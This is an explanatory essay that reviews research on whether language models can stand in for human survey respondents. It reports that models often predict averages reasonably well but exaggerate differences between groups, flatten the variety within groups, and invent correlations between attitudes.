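The 2020 result is impressive because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But the descriptions included each person's party and ideology, which are nearly enough to predict the vote. GPT-3 matched 97% of strong partisans' votes but only 53% to 62% of independents' votes, and random guessing would match about half.

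In a harder test, GPT-3 received a person's answers to eleven survey questions and predicted the twelfth. On average, its predictions were associated with the other answers almost as strongly as people's real answers were. Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers could use simulated respondents to explore ideas about American politics before paying for a real survey. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues later put more emphasis on validating a model's output.

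### Early objections

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with Americans' answers to 1,498 survey questions. They measured how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match the other:

alignment = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)

Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all". Half of people choose the first and half the second, while the model always chooses the first. Half of the model's answers would have to move by one step to match people's answers, so the distance is 0.5 and the alignment is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. A model can therefore score well even if it never gives the answer that half of people chose.

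The researchers also compared 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats and people over 65, with the whole population. Every group was closer to the population than any model was. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually made it slightly better at portraying that group, but it still portrayed some groups better than others. One model, text-davinci-003, typically gave a single answer a probability above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues describe its answers as close to "caricatures" of liberals and moderates, because real liberals disagree with one another.

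In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT adopt different personas and rate how warmly each would feel towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American election survey, but individual ratings varied too little between personas, and the results depended on the wording of the prompt and when the researchers ran it. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two ways of simulating a sample with a newer model, GPT-5.4, and both still differed meaningfully from the human samples.

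### Individuals and totals

These studies disagree partly because they test different things. A simulated survey can predict each person's answer, reproduce the overall split of opinion, or match the true size of the differences between groups, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested all three on the same models in *When Synthetic Users Fail*.

The researchers used ten questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. For each question, four models received descriptions of about 100 participants and gave an answer for each person. The American descriptions included political views and party. The researchers compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with similar demographics. They built the table from half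 of the participants and tested it on the other half.

| Source of the prediction | Correct answers, American survey | Correct answers, World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

No model beat the table, and a slightly more advanced statistical method reached 62.2% on the American survey. The gap on the World Values Survey is smaller than it looks, because many of its questions have ten possible answers and a near miss counts as wrong. On average, the best model's answers were off by 1.83 points and the table's by 1.74.

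The comparison also favours the table, which needs thousands of real answers to the same question. The result shows that a chatbot is no substitute for existing data, but someone who wants to simulate a survey usually doesn't have those answers, and a researcher with a new question has none.

No model can predict people's survey answers perfectly, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, report that people who answered the same personality question twice gave the same answer about 73% of the time. Seven of the nine models tested were more consistent, and one gave the same answer 99% of the time.

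The models did much better on overall opinion. Chen and colleagues measured the mismatch between the real and simulated splits of answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. When the models had to choose one answer for each person, the mismatch on the American survey was 0.056 to 0.090. When they gave a percentage for every possible answer, it fell to between 0.011 and 0.023. A model can get the total right even if it gets every individual wrong. This would happen if 50 of 100 people agreed with a statement and the model predicted that only the other 50 did.

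### Differences between groups

For the third test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in answers a characteristic such as political leaning explains. Suppose three liberals rate their confidence in banks at 2, 4 and 6 out of 10, and three conservatives at 4, 6 and 8. The group averages are 4 and 6, and the overall average is 5. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances from 5:

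9 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 22

If everyone gave their group's average answer, each person would be 1 point from the overall average and the variation would be 6. Political leaning therefore explains 6/22, or 27%, of the variation.

Now suppose that in a model's answers all three liberals say 4 and all three conservatives say 6. The groups are still 2 points apart, but political leaning explains 6/6, or 100%, of the variation. A model can therefore exaggerate this share by placing the groups too far apart, making the people within each group too alike, or both.

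Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. For views on whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, it explained about 10% among real respondents and 60% to 69% in the models' answers. The more capable Claude model exaggerated more than the smaller one in both surveys.

Chen and colleagues also compared the gaps between groups. They took the share of each group that gave a high answer and subtracted the lowest share from the highest. Sonnet's median gap was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey. One question asked whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. The gap between education levels on this question was less than 5 points among real people and 74 points among simulated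 ones.

These comparisons probably overstate the typical exaggeration. The human figures come from the full surveys, but the models' come from only about 100 simulated people per question. If 100 people in seven political groups answered at random, their group would still explain, on average,

(7 − 1) / (100 − 1) = 6%

of the variation. Small samples also widen the gap between the highest and lowest groups. In the American survey, the median excess was only 3 to 10 percentage points, and it covered just three questions. Noise can't turn 1.5% into 67%, but it could account for much of a small excess.

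### Larger samples and a different result

Two European studies have samples large enough to avoid this problem. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to simulate 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey. The descriptions of participants given to the models included personal values as well as demographics. These descriptions explained 19% of the variation in people's answers to 15 attitude questions, but 70% of the variation in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's.

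Part of that increase came from simulated people with similar descriptions being too alike. To separate this from the gaps, one can measure everything against the variation in people's answers. On that scale, the descriptions accounted for 0.192 in people, 0.617 in Gemini and 0.468 in GPT-5-mini. Variation is in squared units, so the typical difference between people with different descriptions was about

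√(0.617 / 0.192) = 1.8

times its real size in Gemini's answers, and 1.6 times in GPT-5-mini's. The models therefore widened the gaps as well as reducing variety. Asking a model the same question again restored little of the missing variety.

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, compared four models' answers about AI with those of more than 10,000 Europeans. On broad questions, the models nearly always put age and education groups in the right order. They estimated the size of the differences less reliably. In their answers, differences between education groups in general attitudes to AI ranged from 1.06 times their real size for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 3.4 times for Grok 4.1 Fast. But on specific workplace uses of AI, such as monitoring staff, all four models shrank the differences between age groups to 52–61% of their real size.

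A third study, *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), found differences of about the right size. The researchers had 37 models fill in questionnaires about work as if they were Lithuanian employees. They then changed one fact in a description and measured how far the answers moved, in standard deviations of real employees' answers.

| Fact changed | Average shift in models' answers | Average difference between real employees |
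|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Woman or man | 0.06 | None detected |

The human data in this comparison are weak, because the study included only 263 employees, 15 of whom had secondary education. The topic may also matter, because writers often link politics to attitudes on gender roles but rarely discuss how secretaries and managers differ in their enthusiasm for reorganisations.

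The results are also easier to reconcile than they look. The models' answers to the questions on work performance and engagement were typically about half as spread out as people's. If the gap between two equally large groups stays the same while the spread within each group halves, a characteristic that explained 5% of the variation would explain about 17%. The Lithuanian models might therefore also have exaggerated group differences by Chen and colleagues' measure.

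### How answers relate to one another

Surveys are often used to study how attitudes fit together, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined this in most detail. Among the real employees, those who felt more positive about change at work were more engaged, and more engaged employees rated their own performance higher. The researchers multiplied the strengths of these two links to measure how strongly attitudes to change are related to performance through engagement:

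0.42 × 0.39 = 0.16

Every model except one got the direction right, but the median model's figure was more than two and a half times the figure for human respondents. Simulated employees who liked change were engaged and productive more consistently than real employees were.

The researchers also chose seven such chains for which people's answers showed no detectable effect. When they combined all the models' answers, four of the seven chains appeared to show real effects. That comparison is unfair to the models, because a combined sample of thousands can detect effects that a sample of 263 people can't. But even with about 100 simulated employees per model, the median model produced two false findings out of seven.

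These errors can mislead a researcher who uses simulated data to predict real outcomes. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a formula for predicting performance to each model's answers and tested it on real employees. For 20 of the 37 models, the formula did worse than assuming that everyone performs at the average level. For four models, it did as well as a formula fitted to real people.

The best model scored 0.81 for overall similarity to the real survey. A statistical program that copied the patterns in other employees' answers, without using a language model, scored 0.82. The simulated people's real answers scored 0.89 rather than 1, because any sample of 100 differs somewhat from the full group. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) similarly reports that half of a human sample predicts the correlations in the other half imperfectly, and that simulated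 samples often did about as well.

### Matching the check to the use

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues conclude that no single score can show whether a simulated survey is good enough. Their framework matches each intended use to its own check: predictions for individuals when filling in missing answers, the overall spread of answers when measuring how divided people are, and differences between groups when comparing them.

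These checks need to be kept apart because the best guess for an individual is usually close to the average for similar people, so good predictions vary less than real answers. In the example about banks, giving everyone their group's average reduces the variation from 22 to 6. Conventional statistical models in the Eurobarometer study predicted individuals better than any chatbot, but their predictions were only about half as spread out as the real answers. Among the chatbots, Claude had the smallest errors for individuals, while GPT-4.1 mini came closer to the overall spread on broad attitudes to AI.

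### Richer descriptions, fine-tuning and corrections

Most of these failures come from models that received a short description and no training on the survey. Telling the model more about each person can improve its predictions. Chidichimo and colleagues, at the company Artificial Societies, gave nine models demographic facts about 430 people, then added those people's earlier survey answers and a structured summary of their self-descriptions. On a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 the worst possible, the extra information reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's average error by more than 0.04 and Claude Opus 5's by almost 0.03. It seemed to make the predictions of a smaller model, Mistral Small, slightly worse.

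These gains are modest. Suchecki and Florès describe 19 studies of "digital twins", models supplied with extensive data about particular people. On average, a twin's answers correlated with the person's at about 0.2. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tried showing models complete sets of real people's answers as examples, but this did not close the gap.

The way a model answers can matter too. Suchecki and Florès also report on a method, developed by PyMC Labs with Colgate-Palmolive, in which the model describes its reaction to a product in its own words and software converts the text into a rating. Across 57 surveys of personal-care products, this ranked the products about 90% as reliably as repeating the survey with people would. The method avoids the forced choices that made slight preferences look strong in earlier cases. However, ranking products by average appeal is a different task from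 measuring how groups of people differ.

Chen and colleagues cite work by Cao and others, who fine-tuned models, meaning they trained them further, on real survey answers to match how opinion splits in different countries. This improved predictions for groups, but the models still struggled to generalise. That is a serious limitation, because such a model is most useful for questions or populations that the survey didn't cover.

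Researchers can also correct a model's answers afterwards. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) simulated a Korean survey about the use of digital services. They used 30% of the real answers to correct the simulation and tested it on the rest. The average error for groups defined by age and sex fell from 18.3 percentage points to 4.9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 15.1 to 4.4 for a Korean model, EXAONE. But using the 30% of real answers alone as the estimate gave a lower error of 3.6 points. The corrected simulation was better only when they had at most a few hundred real answers or, for one model, when they had none from a particular group.

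### A group's attitudes or its stereotype

If a model portrays liberals and conservatives as bitterly divided over banks when they barely differ, its answers are a poor measure of what either group thinks, but they might show what people imagine each group thinks. A model learns about conservatives from what they write and from what others write about them, and a request to answer as a conservative may draw on both. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) raises this possibility after comparing 18 models with an American election survey. The paper reports weaknesses in the results for subgroups, although supporters of synthetic respondents often describe subgroups as a strength of the method.

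A model that exaggerates group differences could then be useful for measuring stereotypes, but exaggeration alone doesn't show that anyone holds them. Suppose 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives agree with a statement. If a model always gives the most likely answer for each group, as some models did with the animals in stories, every simulated liberal agrees and every simulated conservative disagrees. This turns a 10-point difference into a 100-point one, even if everyone who wrote the training text knew the groups were similar.

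Argyle and colleagues' first experiment is the closest to a test on people. In an earlier survey, Americans had written four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. GPT-3 did the same task using descriptions of those participants. Given the description of a strong Republican, for example, it listed liberal, socialist, communist and atheist for Democrats. The researchers then had 2,873 people judge the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The judges thought that people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They rated about 40% of each kind as extreme. They could also guess the writer's party from either kind, but were right more often for the human lists (60.1% against 52.8%).

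GPT-3 could therefore produce party stereotypes much like people's when asked for them. The judges rated the lists' tone and general content, so the experiment doesn't show that each stereotype was as strong in the model as it is in people. It also doesn't show that these stereotypes affect a model's answers when it responds to an ordinary survey question as a Republican.

To tell whether a model's exaggeration of group differences reflects people's stereotypes, researchers would need three sets of answers to the same questions: each group's own answers, other people's guesses at those answers, and the model's answers when prompted to respond as a member of the group. Suppose conservatives and liberals actually differ by 10 points in their confidence in banks, but by 40 in the model's answers. If people guess about 35 points, the model measures the stereotype fairly well, but if they guess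 12, most of the exaggeration comes from the model.

A model's answers could match people's on one question by accident, so the comparison would have to cover many questions and groups. Garg and colleagues did something similar with occupations, checking whether word embeddings and people's ratings departed from employment figures in the same direction. For surveys, researchers could check whether the model exaggerates most where people do. They would also need to ask people from different groups, because conservatives' idea of a liberal may differ from liberals' idea of themselves, and the model's answers might match only one.
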